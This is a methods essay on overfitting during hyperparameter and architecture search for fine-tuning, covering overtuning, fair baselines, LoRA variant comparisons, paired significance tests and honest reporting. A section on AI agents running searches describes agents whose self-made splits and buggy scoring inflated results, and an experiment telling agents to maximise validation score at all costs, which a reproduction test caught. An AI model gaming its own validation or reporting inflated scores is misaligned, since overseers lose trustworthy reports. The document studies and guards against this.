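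Testing on the GLUE server is slow, because at two submissions a day, ten seeds each of a method and its baseline take ten days. Fu and colleagues cited the submission limit as their reason for reporting dev set results instead. GLUE dates from 2018, so a team should check that the server still returns scores before designing a study around it.

In the last row of the table, the team uses no RTE data for selection. It searches on larger tasks, freezes the head, and reports results on tasks that weren't part of the search. A tenth of SST-2's training set is more than 6,700 sentences, enough to reveal differences between heads that 249 RTE pairs can't. Reporting on different tasks is also a harder test of the head, which has to work on tasks it wasn't chosen for.

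This works only as far as the best choice carries over between tasks. The best learning rate often doesn't. In the SuperGLUE experiments, for example, RTE runs failed at twice the learning rate that worked for the GLUE version. Fu and colleagues tuned one setting in their method, the number of preparatory training steps, separately on seven tasks and ended up with values from 600 to 2,000. Some of that variation is surely noise, because a few hundred examples are too few to distinguish 600 steps from 700. A reasonable compromise is to search for the architecture on large tasks and tune only the learning rate on held-out RTE pairs.

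The team should name the reporting tasks before the search starts. If it evaluates on eight tasks and then leaves out the three where the head did badly, it has used the reporting data for selection. RTE appears in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, so searching on one version and reporting on the other is also tuning on the test data.

### Overtuning

All of this assumes a search of twenty candidates. Over hundreds, the validation score keeps rising, because the search only ever replaces its current best with something that scores higher. The true quality of the current best can meanwhile fall. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer define this loss precisely. At any point in a search, the *incumbent* is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Then

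overtuning = true error of the current incumbent − lowest true error of any incumbent so far.

They also divide the overtuning by the largest true improvement that any incumbent made over the first configuration, which gives the *relative* overtuning. Suppose the first configuration has a true error of 30%, a later incumbent reaches 25%, and the search ends on one with 27%. The overtuning is two percentage points and the relative overtuning is 2/5, so the search lost 40% of its largest improvement. If it had ended at 31%, the relative overtuning would be 1.2, and the team would have done better to keep the first configuration.

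Overtuning is never larger than selection regret over the configurations tried, because regret also counts good configurations that never held the top validation score. If every validation score is three points too high, the scores are optimistic, but the configurations are still in the right order and there is no overtuning.

Schneider and his co-authors reanalysed seven published collections of hyperparameter searches that recorded both validation and test scores, mostly for classifiers of tabular data. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1, and about 10% were above 1, meaning the chosen configuration had a worse test score than the starting one. These shares leave out the 38.5% of searches that improved the test score by less than a tenth of a point, for which relative overtuning is meaningless. The rate varied a great deal between collections.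 One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches overtuned and more than 15% did so severely.

I would not carry the 10% over to fine-tuning, since the models and datasets are so different. The conditions that made overtuning more likely are more useful, and one of the seven collections varied them systematically. It includes 14,400 searches of 500 random configurations each, covering four kinds of classifier and samples of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples. Going from 500 to 5,000 examples roughly halved the odds of overtuning. The three flexible classifiers had three to five times the odds of the simplest one, a linear model. The odds also rose with search length, but levelled off after roughly three quarters of the 500 configurations.

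### Which remedies have evidence behind them

More validation data is the remedy with the best support, and cross-validation is the cheapest way to get it. For the linear model tuned for accuracy on 500 examples, Schneider and colleagues' statistical model estimates that holding out a fifth of the data for validation made the selected configuration's validation score 3.0 points too high and left its true accuracy 1.1 points below that of the best configuration tried. Five-fold cross-validation reduced these gaps to 1.0 and 0.5 points. Repeating it five times with new divisions reduced them to 0.2 and 0.3 points, but that takes 25 training runs per configuration, which few fine-tuning teams could manage.

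Reshuffling, which means drawing a new validation split for every configuration, takes no extra compute, but the evidence for it is mixed. Overall, it made overtuning slightly more likely. It helped in one setting, where the search used a single held-out split and optimized ROC AUC (a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones). There it cut the odds of overtuning by about a quarter and the regret by 0.6 points, even though the winner's validation score became 5.5 points more inflated.

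With one fixed split, a whole region of similar configurations can share the same luck, and the search settles there. Drawing new splits scatters the luck, so the winning score is higher but the search is less likely to end up in the wrong region. GLUE's small tasks mostly use accuracy, for which new splits have no such clear benefit, so I'd keep the split fixed and cross-validate if possible.

Stopping a search early may modestly reduce overtuning. The reanalysis tested this with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose the next configuration. The search stopped once the likely remaining gain was smaller than the noise in the cross-validation score. Where overtuning occurred, it was about a quarter smaller with early stopping. This was measured only with five-fold cross-validation, where overtuning was already mild. Stopping early also risks missing a better configuration,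 but the compute it saves may be reason enough to do it.

In this comparison, Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. Fregonara and colleagues expected it to overfit more than random search. One of the two programs tested also found slightly better configurations than random search did.

Retraining the finalists with new seeds before choosing among them is popular advice with little direct evidence, though the arithmetic favours it. In the measurements by Zhou and colleagues, two seeds of the same RoBERTa model disagreed on 7.2% of RTE's dev pairs. With 249 pairs, that much disagreement makes a single score vary by about 1.2 points, and averaging four new runs halves the variation. The average should leave out the original run, because its high score is the reason the head became a finalist. More seeds don't help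 against a head that happens to suit these 249 pairs, so it is better to retrain the finalists on other splits as well. A system called ML-Plan does something like this, re-evaluating its best candidates on the full, reshuffled training data.

The other is to prefer the simpler of two tied configurations. On 249 pairs, a sensible definition of a tie is a gap of up to one standard error, which is two points or five pairs. The linear model's resistance to overtuning fits this advice, as does the loss of Cawley and Talbot's flexible classifier to its own special case, but neither result tests the rule. A related method, which picks a configuration somewhat below the top validation score, worked on noisy data but was too cautious when there was little noise. In fine-tuning, "simpler" isn't always well defined. For example, a smaller adapter with a higher learning rate is not obviously simpler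 than a larger one with a lower rate. The rule's surest benefit is a cheaper model, probably with little loss in performance.

One remedy is to hold out a third set, used only to choose among the search's best configurations. Lévesque tuned classifiers on 118 datasets and found that this made the final models worse, because it left fewer examples for the search. I don't think RTE has enough examples to spare for a third set.

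### When AI agents run the search

Language-model agents now write training code, run it, read the validation score and try again for hours or days. They reuse a validation set faster than any person could, and several 2026 experiments measured the effects of this reuse.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 30 past Kaggle contests and recorded its rank among the human entrants as a percentile. They split each contest's labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final submission. The agent never saw the labels in the two smaller parts, and a separate program did the scoring. The agent reached an average percentile of 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours.

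When the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores, they reached 56.8 and then stalled at 56.3. Earlier work attributed this kind of stagnation to overfitting, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute it to unreliable evaluation (lucky splits, and bugs that produced perfect scores). With fixed hidden labels, they found that choosing the final submission on the data that guided the search did almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%. This supports their explanation and is another reason not to set aside scarce examples for a third set. But the comparison changes the splits, the hidden labels and the outside scoring all at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most.

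They also compared the submission selected using the agent's validation data with the one that scored best on the test set. The gap was about four percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. This gap overstates what better selection could gain, because a submission picked for its test score owes part of its lead to luck.

The same gap depends on how the agent organises its work. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave agents 24 hours per contest. When an agent worked in one long session, the submission it chose scored 1.9 points below the best one on the test set. When it made a series of fresh starts and submitted the attempt with the best validation score, the gap was 6.8 points. They suggest that the long session kept reusing the same validation code, which made its scores comparable with one another.

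That explanation fits the experiment by Viakhirev and colleagues, in which the winner's score was far more inflated when candidates were scored on separate questions than when they were scored on the same ones. An agent that starts afresh may build a new validation split each time, and the best score then partly reflects which split was easiest. Likewise, three colleagues who each search for a head need to share one selection set, or their best scores can't be compared.

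In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, with 100 experiments per run and 324 runs in all. At the end of each run, the benchmark took the code with the best validation score and tested it once. They measured improvement over a baseline on a scale where 1 is usually the full distance from the worst possible score to the best. Average test improvements were between 0.13 and 0.19, while the validation and test improvements of the same code differed by 0.025 to 0.045 on average, depending on the agent. So the gains were mostly real. Zou and colleagues recorded only the size of these gaps, not their direction. They also did not look for the code with the best test score, so the gaps don't measure regret.

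The validation gains in the molecular search by Ning and colleagues carried over much less to held-out data. Their agents rewrote the model code over 100 trials, and the search scored each version by its average improvement over a strong baseline on 22 datasets. The validation improvement rose steadily to 4.1%. On held-out molecules, the improvement stayed near zero throughout and the chosen version beat the baseline by only 0.3%, so nearly all of the apparent progress came from overfitting the validation data.

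Ning and colleagues attribute this to picking the maximum of many noisy scores on small validation sets. But the gap was already there in the first version the agents kept, so part of it may be a lasting difference between the validation and test molecules. On four other datasets, the same method found changes to the model code that improved validation scores by 6.6% and held-out scores by 4.2%. The validation scores alone were not enough to tell which of the two gains was real.

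### Strategies that fit into a few tokens

The agents in those experiments mostly overfitted less than the worst-case theory of adaptive searches allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, test one explanation, that good training strategies are short. A strategy usually consists of a few familiar choices, such as an architecture, an optimiser and a batch size, and these can't hold much information about a particular validation set.

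To test this, they had an agent search for good models on each of eight datasets, including SST-2, using validation scores. A second agent condensed the winning strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A third agent trained a model using the note and the training data, without access to the first agent's code or the validation set. At 38 of the 41 points where the search had found a new best model, the third agent's model came within 5% of that model's score or beat it. For one language model, a 16-token note was enough, but an 8-token note had no room for the batch size and performance collapsed.

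They also told the search agent only whether each model beat the previous best, instead of giving it the validation score. The agent found models at least as good on all eight datasets. This is a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, and it can be implemented with a script that prints "better" or "not better".

The researchers then tried to make the theory fail by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. An agent working from a 128-token note failed to reproduce any of those 38 results. It also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, so the test caught every inflated result but gave some false alarms. A fine-tuning team can run a similar test by describing the winning configuration in two sentences, giving that description and the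 training data to a colleague, and checking whether the colleague gets the same gain.

The mathematics behind this is simple. Suppose the final choice is one of M options fixed before anyone sees the n validation examples. Then, with probability 1 − δ, no option's validation accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

With 277 pairs and δ = 5%, the limit is 8.2 points for one model and 11.0 for twenty heads, so choosing among twenty options adds less than three points to the worst case. The number of options has to be enormous to raise the limit much, and a short description keeps that number small.

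On RTE, however, the guarantee soon becomes useless, and even a head that takes one line to describe can win on 249 pairs by luck. For a 32-token note with a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is 83 points. For the one-bit method, with 50 models and at most seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about 10 points at the first improvement and 20 at the seventh. All eight of their validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and most had 20,000 or more, so their agents had far less noise to exploit than anyone who tunes on RTE.

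## Comparing the chosen configuration with baselines

Suppose a team searches over twenty heads on held-out training pairs, freezes the best one, and scores it on dev pairs it has not used for any decision. The usual baseline is a plain classification head trained at the learning rate in somebody's public code. Neither score is inflated, but the comparison is unfair because the team tuned only the new head.

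Comparing a tuned model with an untuned baseline can produce a sizeable unfair advantage. In the earlier example, the winner of a search over twenty heads was truly about 1.8 points better than an average head. Twenty settings of the plain head might vary just as much. If its default setting is an average one, the new head will win by about 1.8 points on fresh data even when the two designs are equally good. More reporting data won't expose the problem, because the tuned model really is better than the untuned one. The team will credit the gap to the new head when it came from the tuning.

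### Retuning plain LoRA

The best recent evidence on this comes from research on LoRA, the PEFT method that writes the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. Researchers have published dozens of variants, usually with a table in which the variant beats plain LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers tuned plain LoRA in 64 of these papers. In 46 of them, they tried only one or two learning rates. Only one paper varied the learning rate, the batch size and the rank.

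Lee and colleagues then reran the comparison with a learning-rate search for every method, as did He, Ye and colleagues (2026) in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*.

| | Lee and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | LoRA and 9 variants, all ten in two settings and five or fewer elsewhere | LoRA and 19 variants |
| Models | Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B | RoBERTa-base, Llama-3.1-8B, an image model (CLIP) |
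| Tasks | maths, code, commonsense questions, following instructions | 22 by their count, including GLUE, maths, code and image classification |
| Learning rates per method | up to 16 | 7 on GLUE, 8 on maths and code, 10 on images |
| Other settings searched | batch size and rank, for some models | none in the main experiments |
| Runs per configuration | 3 (1 for the Llama models) | 1, in over 3,000 experiments |

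Lee and colleagues' results for PiSSA, a well-known LoRA variant, show why comparing methods at a single learning rate is misleading. PiSSA starts LoRA's two thin matrices from the strongest components of the pretrained weights, whereas plain LoRA starts one at random and the other at zero. The results are accuracies on maths problems for Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over three runs at rank 128.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
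|---|---|---|
| 0.000011 | 43.1 | 48.8 |
| 0.00002 | 48.4 | **49.4** |
| 0.00011 | 49.5 | 47.1 |
| 0.0002 | **49.6** | 43.8 |

PiSSA is 5.7 points better than plain LoRA when both use a learning rate of 0.000011, and 5.8 points worse when both use 0.0002. At their best learning rates (in bold), they are 0.2 points apart. In classical theory, the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to how sharply the loss curves where training starts. Lee and colleagues measured this curvature and found it about ten times higher for PiSSA than for plain LoRA, which matches the tenfold difference between the two methods' best learning rates.

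The best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other in this setting. In the other settings, the gap between the best and worst method was mostly between 0.4 and 2.2 points, and the order of the methods changed with the LoRA rank. For example, PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.7 points on Gemma at low ranks but led it by 0.3 points at the highest rank.

He et al. found the same thing with more variants. On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school maths problems, eleven of the nineteen variants beat plain LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00005. When each method got its best learning rate, only LoRA+ and RandLoRA did, each by a single question. On a code-writing test, RandLoRA and one other variant beat plain LoRA by one to two points.

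These experiments also have weaknesses. Six of the nineteen variants got their best GSM8K score at 0.001, the highest learning rate tried, so their true peaks may lie beyond the grid. HiRA, one of the six, gained 5.6 points in the last step of the grid. Both groups compare the peaks of test-score curves, so every peak is somewhat inflated, though similar grids should make the inflation similar across methods. Lee and colleagues name LoRA-One as a possible exception to their conclusion, because its inventors reported a lead of about two points even after a broad search. He and colleagues, using a newer Llama model, found that it scored 0.8 points below plain LoRA on GSM8K.

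Together, the two studies provide strong evidence that many published leads over LoRA came from the learning rate. Their evidence that no variant is better than LoRA is weaker, because with one to three runs per configuration, neither study could reliably detect a half-point advantage.

### What to hold equal

A comparison can support two different claims. The narrower one, that one frozen configuration is more accurate than another, is useful for choosing between two trained models to deploy, and it doesn't require equal tuning. Papers that introduce a method usually make a broader claim, that the method *together with the way people tune it* gives better results than the alternative for the same effort. To support that claim, a team has to run the whole tuning procedure for both methods with the same search budget.

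A reasonable start is to try as many configurations of the baseline as of the new heads. If the team tried twenty heads at four learning rates each, it should also try eighty configurations of the plain head, varying the learning rate, number of epochs, weight decay and whatever else its users would normally tune. Checkpoints count too, so the team should score the new heads and the plain head equally often during training. A baseline number copied from another paper can't meet this standard, because the size of its search is unknown and the search may have used the reporting set.

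Trying the same number of configurations for each method can still favour one side if the search ranges differ. Eight learning rates centred on the new method's optimum are a poor search for a baseline that needs a rate ten times higher. Using an identical grid doesn't fix this, as HiRA shows. A practical rule is to extend the grid for any method whose best score lies at the grid's edge, as readily for the baseline as for the new method.

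Configurations can also differ in how much compute they need. He and colleagues timed plain LoRA at 4 hours 42 minutes on one GPU and the version of RandLoRA they evaluated at 13 hours 24 minutes. The same compute would cover nearly three LoRA configurations for each RandLoRA one, so giving each method the same number of GPU-hours would favour plain LoRA more than giving each the same number of configurations.

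The same principle applies when the baseline is a different pretrained model. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same fine-tuning on each of 24 benchmarks, including RTE, MRPC and CoLA. They trained every model for five epochs at each of three learning rates and used separate validation data to choose which checkpoint to keep. Without fine-tuning, two benchmarks ranked a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time on average (a Kendall's τ of 0.52). With equal fine-tuning, that rose to about 88% (0.76). This suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from how well each model happened to be prepared for each test, though agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are right.

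### The expected best score at each budget

The result of a comparison can depend on the size of the tuning budget, even when every model gets the same one. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposes estimating and reporting the *expected best validation score* for every budget up to the number of configurations tried.

Suppose someone draws N configurations at random, trains them all and sorts their validation scores from lowest (v₁) to highest (v_N). If they had tried only n configurations, the chance that all n landed among the lowest i scores would be (i/N)ⁿ. Subtracting the same quantity for i − 1 gives the chance that the best of the n was exactly vᵢ. Therefore

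expected best of n = Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ].

Suppose the plain head is easy to tune and scores 70, 71, 71, 72 and 72 with five random configurations, while the new head is sensitive to the configuration and scores 55, 60, 68, 74 and 75. With a budget of two configurations, the chance of finding the new head's top score is 1 − (4/5)² = 0.36. The chance that each lower score is the best found can be calculated in the same way.

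| Configurations tried | Plain head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 66.4 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 70.7 |
| 3 | 71.8 | 72.6 |
| 5 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

The plain head is better for somebody who will try one or two configurations, and the new head is better for somebody who will try three or more. Dodge et al. found several published comparisons in which a larger or smaller tuning budget would have reversed the conclusion.

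In He and colleagues' GLUE averages, plain LoRA peaked at 79.7 and MoSLoRA, a variant with a small extra matrix between LoRA's two thin ones, peaked at 79.6. But MoSLoRA also worked well at much higher learning rates. If a user picks learning rates at random from the seven in the grid, the formula gives MoSLoRA 67.3 and plain LoRA 61.4 for one try, and 77.7 and 74.3 for three. A table of peak scores would hide this advantage, though its size depends on the grid. A user who already knows that LoRA works well at a rate near 0.0001 would gain much less from MoSLoRA.

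The formula assumes that the configurations were drawn at random, so a team that adjusted its choices by hand as it went along can't use it. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang et al., 2020) points out that the formula also gives slightly low answers, because it can draw the same configuration twice. That is why the new head gets 74.1 for a budget of five when the best of those five scored 75. The *Show Your Work* team tested an unbiased version in 2021 and found it noisier and more likely to lead to wrong conclusions about which of two models was better.

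A more serious limit is that the curve uses validation scores, so it includes the upward bias that comes from picking the highest one. Twenty equally good heads on RTE's dev set would still produce a curve that climbs by about 2.5 points. If one method's scores are noisier than the other's, its curve climbs faster for that reason alone, and the two curves can cross even when the methods are equally good. The team can remove this bias by keeping the configurations in order of validation score, keeping the weights in square brackets, and replacing each validation score with the same configuration's score on the reporting set. The result is the average reporting score of the configuration the search would have picked. The team should compute it only once, after the search is over, because doing so reveals every configuration's reporting score.

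### Random architectures as a baseline

When a program has searched over architectures, beating the standard head isn't enough to show that the search algorithm helped, because the lead could also come from a space of mostly good designs or from a better training recipe. A random baseline removes only the algorithm. The team draws designs at random from the same space, trains them in the same way and picks one using the same selection examples.

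Two papers made this baseline standard for image and language networks. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, then a leading search method, on an image task and a language-modelling task. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2020), Yang, Esperança and Carlucci compared eight search methods with the *average* randomly drawn architecture on five image datasets. Many of the methods struggled to beat it, and the training recipe affected final accuracy more than the architecture did.

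The average random design is much easier to beat than the best of many random designs. A search program that tried twenty heads and beat the average by 1.8 points would only have matched random search, which gets the same gain in the earlier example. To show that the algorithm helps, the team has to let random search try the same number of configurations. The team should also repeat both searches, because either one can do well by chance in a single run.

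A later benchmark, NAS-Bench-101 (2019), is a table of scores for about 423,000 small image networks, trained in advance so that anyone can simulate a search by looking up results. On it, evolutionary search and some forms of Bayesian optimisation beat random search once they had tried enough networks. But *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) compared search methods on 25 combinations of search space and dataset and found that many conclusions from a few such benchmarks did not carry over to the others. A search over classification heads is a new space with a small budget, so an algorithm's earlier wins are weak evidence that it will beat random search in this setting.

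### Testing two models on the same examples

After both searches, the team has a new head and a tuned plain head to compare on the 277 dev pairs. Suppose the new head gets 214 pairs right (77.3%) and the plain head gets 206 (74.4%). If the team treats these as two independent scores, the gap of 2.9 points has a standard error of 3.6 points. But both heads were tested on the same pairs, so the team can compare their answers on each pair.

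| | Plain head right | Plain head wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New head right | 196 | 18 |
| New head wrong | 10 | 53 |

Only the 28 pairs that exactly one head gets right help show which head is better. If the heads were equally good, these pairs would be like 28 tosses of a fair coin, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10, in either direction, would be 0.18. This is the exact form of *McNemar's test*. Luck could therefore easily produce this result, even though the paired standard error (1.9 points) is about half the unpaired one. For the probability to fall below 0.05, the split would have to be at least 20 to 8, a gap of 4.3 points.

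The team can run the same test on GLUE's hidden test set without seeing its labels. In a two-label task, when two models disagree, exactly one is right. The team counts the disagreements from its own prediction files and gets the difference in correct answers from the server's two scores. Half the sum of these two numbers is the number of disagreements the better model got right, accurate to a pair or two if the server rounds its scores. At the same rates on 3,000 pairs, the heads would disagree on about 303, and the new head would get 87 more right than the other, a lead of five standard errors.

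The team should run the test once, on the frozen head. If it tests all twenty heads against the baseline and reports the smallest p-value, it is again picking the head that benefited most from chance.

McNemar's test compares two trained models. A claim about methods must also hold when the models are retrained, so the team needs several runs of each method, which it can still compare example by example. For each of the 277 dev examples, it takes the share of the new head's ten runs that were correct and subtracts the plain head's share. The average of these differences is the gap in accuracy, and their spread gives a standard error that reflects the choice of examples and much of the noise from seeds.

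Pairing runs by data split usually cancels much of the noise, while pairing them by seed rarely does. An unlucky split lowers both heads' scores, and taking the difference removes that shared drop. The team should therefore train both heads on every split and analyse the differences. Its splits overlap, so the usual standard error is too small. Nadeau and Bengio (2003) proposed a correction that replaces 1/J in the variance of the average over J splits with 1/J + (test examples / training examples). With ten splits that each hold out a tenth of the data, the corrected standard error is 1.45 times the usual one.

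The average gap doesn't determine how often the better method wins, so Bouthillier and colleagues recommend also estimating the *probability that one method beats the other* when each runs once with fresh seeds and a fresh split. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their noise is independent, and the true gap is Δ, this probability is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below Δ/(√2 × σ). With σ = 2.4, the new head wins about 62% of the time if its true gain is 1 point, and about 81% if it is 3 points. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest 75% as the threshold for an improvement worth having, and calculate that 29 paired runs are enough to detect it reliably. Ten runs are too few, because a head that wins seven of them could plausibly have a true probability of winning anywhere from 35% to 93%.

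### One task behind an average

Papers on fine-tuning often summarise GLUE with one average over its tasks, which counts a task with 71 dev examples as much as one with thousands. The GLUE results from He and colleagues show how this can be a problem. He and colleagues report the best test score across ten epochs, and the sizes of the steps between scores show that their test sets for the small tasks are the official dev sets. They single out RaSA, a LoRA variant that shares part of its matrices between layers, as clearly better than plain LoRA, with a peak average of 81.4 against 79.7.

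More than half of that 1.7-point lead comes from WNLI, the tiny pronoun task that most papers leave out. RaSA got 40 of the 71 examples right and plain LoRA got 34, so a difference of six examples accounts for 0.9 points of the lead. A model that gives every example the more common label also gets 40 right, as did many of the runs that failed to learn anything. Without WNLI, RaSA's lead is 0.9 points, nearly all of it from CoLA and from seven sentence pairs in RTE. RaSA was behind plain LoRA on three of the other six tasks.

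Both averages use a single learning rate for all the tasks. At a learning rate of 0.0005, plain LoRA scored higher than RaSA on CoLA and RTE but failed completely on QQP, which lowered its average. If each method uses its best learning rate on each task, plain LoRA averages 81.9 and RaSA 81.7. These scores are more optimistic because they pick the best of seven learning rates on the same dev sets, but the rule is the same for both methods. Across the same 126 training runs, RaSA therefore does better if one learning rate has to serve all nine tasks, and plain LoRA does very slightly better if users can tune it for each task.

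## Writing up the result

Readers can redo the comparison between RaSA and plain LoRA because He and colleagues published a score for every learning rate on every task. If they had published only the two peak averages, nobody outside the project could have found that RaSA's lead depended on using one learning rate for all the tasks. Most papers report much less, and readers can learn almost nothing about the search from the final configuration alone.

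Readers can't tell from a reported prompt, head or learning rate how much tuning went into choosing it. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Silver (2026) kept adjusting one prompt until a language model solved 80% of ten planning puzzles, and adjusted another in the opposite direction until the model solved 30%. Both prompts read like sensible instructions, and Silver concedes that a reviewer could not tell from the text how much adjusting went into either. Similarly, an adapter of size 64 trained at a learning rate of 0.00003 looks the same in a report whether it was the first configuration the team tried or the ninetieth.

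### What a reader needs to know

To judge a reported score, a reader needs the following from the team:

- The search space, meaning every head design and the range of each hyperparameter. Without the ranges, a reader can't tell whether the best learning rate lay at the edge of the grid, or whether the grid suited one method better than the other.
- The number of configurations, seeds and checkpoints the team scored, including those it gave up on. The more candidates there were, the more the winner's score is likely to overstate its quality. Abandoned heads count because the team would have published one of them if it had won.
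- The selection set and its size, which determine how easily a worse head could have won.
- The reporting set, its size, and how often anyone scored a model on it. Repeated looks with changes in between turn it into a selection set.
- The stopping rule, for the search as well as for each training run. A team that keeps designing heads until one beats the baseline will eventually get a win, even if none of the heads is really better.
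- The tuning budget of the baselines. A longer search for one side can produce a lead by itself.
- The mean and standard deviation over runs with fresh seeds, and whether the data split varied too.
- Whether the headline number is a mean, a median or a best run. The best of ten runs lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so a reader who knows the number of runs can roughly convert one into the other.

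A log with one line per run covers most of this and lets readers do their own analysis. *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics* (2026) found that hyperparameter choices can reverse the ranking of language models, and recommends reporting how performance varies across the whole configuration space.

Authors tend to leave out the details of their search. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) checked 168 papers on optimisation algorithms modelled on natural selection. The papers consistently reported aggregated results, but reported the parameter ranges used in tuning far less reliably. An older survey of 400 papers from two large AI conferences, cited in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), found that the average paper documented only 20–30% of what a reader would need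 to reproduce it.

### One result, written twice

Suppose the team has followed the procedure for a clean search. It picked a head on held-out training pairs, froze it, retrained it with ten new seeds and scored those ten runs on RTE's 277 dev pairs. The paper could still summarise the work like this:

> Our new classification head reaches 80.1% on RTE, improving on the standard head (75.1%) by five points.

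Both numbers are real. The first is the best of the ten runs, and the second is a single run of the standard head at the settings in somebody's public code. Here is the same work reported honestly:

> On RTE's dev set, the new head averaged 77.2% over ten runs (standard deviation 1.9) and the standard head averaged 76.4% (standard deviation 1.8). The gap of 0.8 points has a 95% interval from −2.1 to 3.7, so we cannot tell which head is better. We tried 92 configurations of each head and chose one for each using 249 held-out training pairs. We scored models on the dev set only after freezing both choices.

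A table in the appendix carries the rest.

| | New head | Standard head |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | 23 designs, 4 learning rates each | random draws of learning rate, weight decay, warm-up length and batch size |
| Configurations scored | 92, of which 12 belong to three designs we dropped | 92 |
| Seeds per configuration | 1 | 1 |
| Selection set | 249 held-out training pairs | the same |
| Stopping rule for training | 5 epochs, keep the best (the 4th) | 5 epochs, keep the best (the 3rd) |
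| Stopping rule for the search | end of the list | 92 draws |
| Winner's score on the selection set | 81.1 | 79.9 |
| Reporting set | 277 dev pairs, scored once after freezing | the same |
| Final runs (new seeds, same training data) | 10 | 10 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 77.2, 1.9 | 76.4, 1.8 |
| Best run | 80.1 | 79.1 |
| One run at the public default settings | none | 75.1 |

With the table, a reader can break down the five-point difference: 2.9 points come from reporting the best run instead of the average, 1.3 come from leaving the standard head untuned, and 0.8 remain. Readers who prefer best runs can compare 80.1 with 79.1. The new head's score fell from 81.1 on the selection set to 77.2 on pairs that the search had not used. The standard head's score fell by nearly as much, which is about what one would expect after picking the best of 92.

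The interval assumes a standard error of 1.5 points for the gap, which covers variation from both the seeds and the choice of dev pairs. With that much noise, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about four points or more (2.8 × 1.5). The paper should report this too, because readers could otherwise take "we found no difference" as evidence that the two heads are equally good.

### When no untouched data remain

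Suppose instead that the team scored all eighty of its planned configurations on the dev set before anyone thought about reporting. It still has several honest ways to proceed.

Labeling the score as tuned on the test set takes the least work. Fregonara and colleagues ask researchers who tune on the test set to disclose it, and their results support comparing such scores only with other test-tuned scores. The label belongs next to the number in the results table, because researchers copy numbers into later papers without the footnotes. The team should also run a search of the same size for the baseline on the same pairs.

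The team can also estimate how large the bias might be. If its eighty configurations were equally good and any two of them differed on 10% of the pairs, the normal approximation would put the winner's score about 3.3 points too high. The variance bounds would guarantee only that the bias is at most about 24 points, which is too loose to help. Neither figure covers a search that used earlier scores to design later heads. So the team can fairly write "probably two to four points too high" beside the score, but it would not be fair to subtract 3.3 and report the result as the head's accuracy.

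Fresh data are better than either. For RTE, the team can use the hidden test set on the GLUE server if the server still returns scores. For a private task, the team can label new examples. If the frozen head and the baseline differ on 10% of the pairs, the gap between them has a standard error of 1.8 points with 300 new pairs and 1.0 with 1,000. The team has to score both models on the new pairs because new examples are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones, as Recht and colleagues found with ImageNet.

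### SIREN, a selection-aware method

The remaining option is a statistical method that takes the selection into account. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose one called SIREN. They designed it for people who search over prompts rather than fine-tuned heads, but it needs only each candidate's score on each example, so it would work on a team's saved prediction files. It goes as follows:

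1. Run the search on its own set of examples, then freeze a shortlist of the best candidates. Nobody adds to the list or edits it afterwards.
2. Take a pool of evaluation items that the search never used, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights, so that better candidates get more weight.
4. Score every candidate on the second half and take the average with those weights.
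5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random splits (Zhang and colleagues use ten) and average the results.
6. Bootstrap over items to get a confidence interval. SIREN calculates how much each item influenced the final figure, both by changing the weights and by changing the scores. It then multiplies these influences by random numbers 2,000 times and measures how much the total varies.

The last step takes little compute because it doesn't rerun the search or the splits. In one test, it took 7.5 milliseconds, while resampling the items and repeating the whole procedure took 281 milliseconds and gave nearly identical intervals.

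SIREN uses weights instead of picking the winner in each split because, when two candidates are almost equally good, a few items decide which one wins, and the bootstrap doesn't account for that noise. In simulations with 500 items, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the method picked winners, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% when it used weights.

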